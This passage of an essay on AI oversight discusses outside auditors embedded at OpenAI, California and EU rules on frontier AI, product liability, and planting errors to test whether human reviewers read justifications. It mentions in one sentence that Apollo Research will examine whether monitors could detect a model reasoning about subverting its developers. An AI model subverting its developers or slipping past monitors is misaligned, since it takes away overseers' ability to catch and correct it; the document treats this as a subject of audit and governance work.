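An outside auditor can read what a company won't publish, and doesn't share the company's interest in a quick release. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, examining among other things whether monitors could detect a model reasoning about subverting its developers. Such audits take up scarce expert time and risk leaking secrets.

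thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Altman had promised them the same access as employees, and that this falls short. Under the agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. That is a useful safeguard. The public would still be relying on a proxy reader, who can report that she understood the justification but can't pass the understanding on.

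Legal duties of this kind are still limited. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. It takes advice from outside experts "as available and appropriate". California's law requires large developers to publish a framework, including how they use third parties to assess risks, but doesn't require them to pass an audit. The state can fine them up to a million dollars for breaking their own framework. The EU code goes further and calls for tests by qualified outside evaluators, but companies choose whether to sign it, and it allows exceptions, for example when a company has searched and found nobody suitable. In September, Lehane (2026)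 announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements.

None of these rules specifies how well an auditor must understand the model. An auditor can therefore complete an audit by checking only that a document exists and has the right headings and signatures. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can also avoid the demanding ones.

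### Liability

The last resort is to make someone pay damages when a bad justification leads to harm. That way, nobody has to decide beforehand what every overseer needs. A company that expects to defend its reasoning in court has an incentive to make it clear and to keep records of who checked it.

Victims usually struggle to show what went wrong inside a complex product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, and to present it in an easily understandable form if the cost is proportionate. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive therefore contains an accessibility requirement with a named reader and a penalty, but it covers injuries,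 damaged property and lost data, so the bank's customer couldn't use it to claim compensation for a poor return on her savings.

Liability is also slow, and trials are expensive. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so the threat is weakest for the worst harms. Companies can also protect themselves with formalities, such as producing thousands of pages of disclosures that no user will read, or having an employee click "I have reviewed this recommendation" before each decision. After an accident, the company can use the record as evidence that a human was in charge. The Ministry of Defence tries to prevent a related evasion by stating that following a regulator's or adviser's recommendations doesn't transfer responsibility for safety to them.

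Someone has to check that reviewers read the justifications they sign, and auditors are in the best position to do it. Auditors can't read every justification that a company's AI systems produce, but they could plant errors in some of the ones its reviewers receive. Auditors would choose the errors, so the company couldn't pick easy ones, and they would be testing the people who make the decisions rather than a better-informed stand-in. If the reviewers missed too many errors, the company would have to give them more time, get clearer justifications, or stop treating their signatures as a safeguard.
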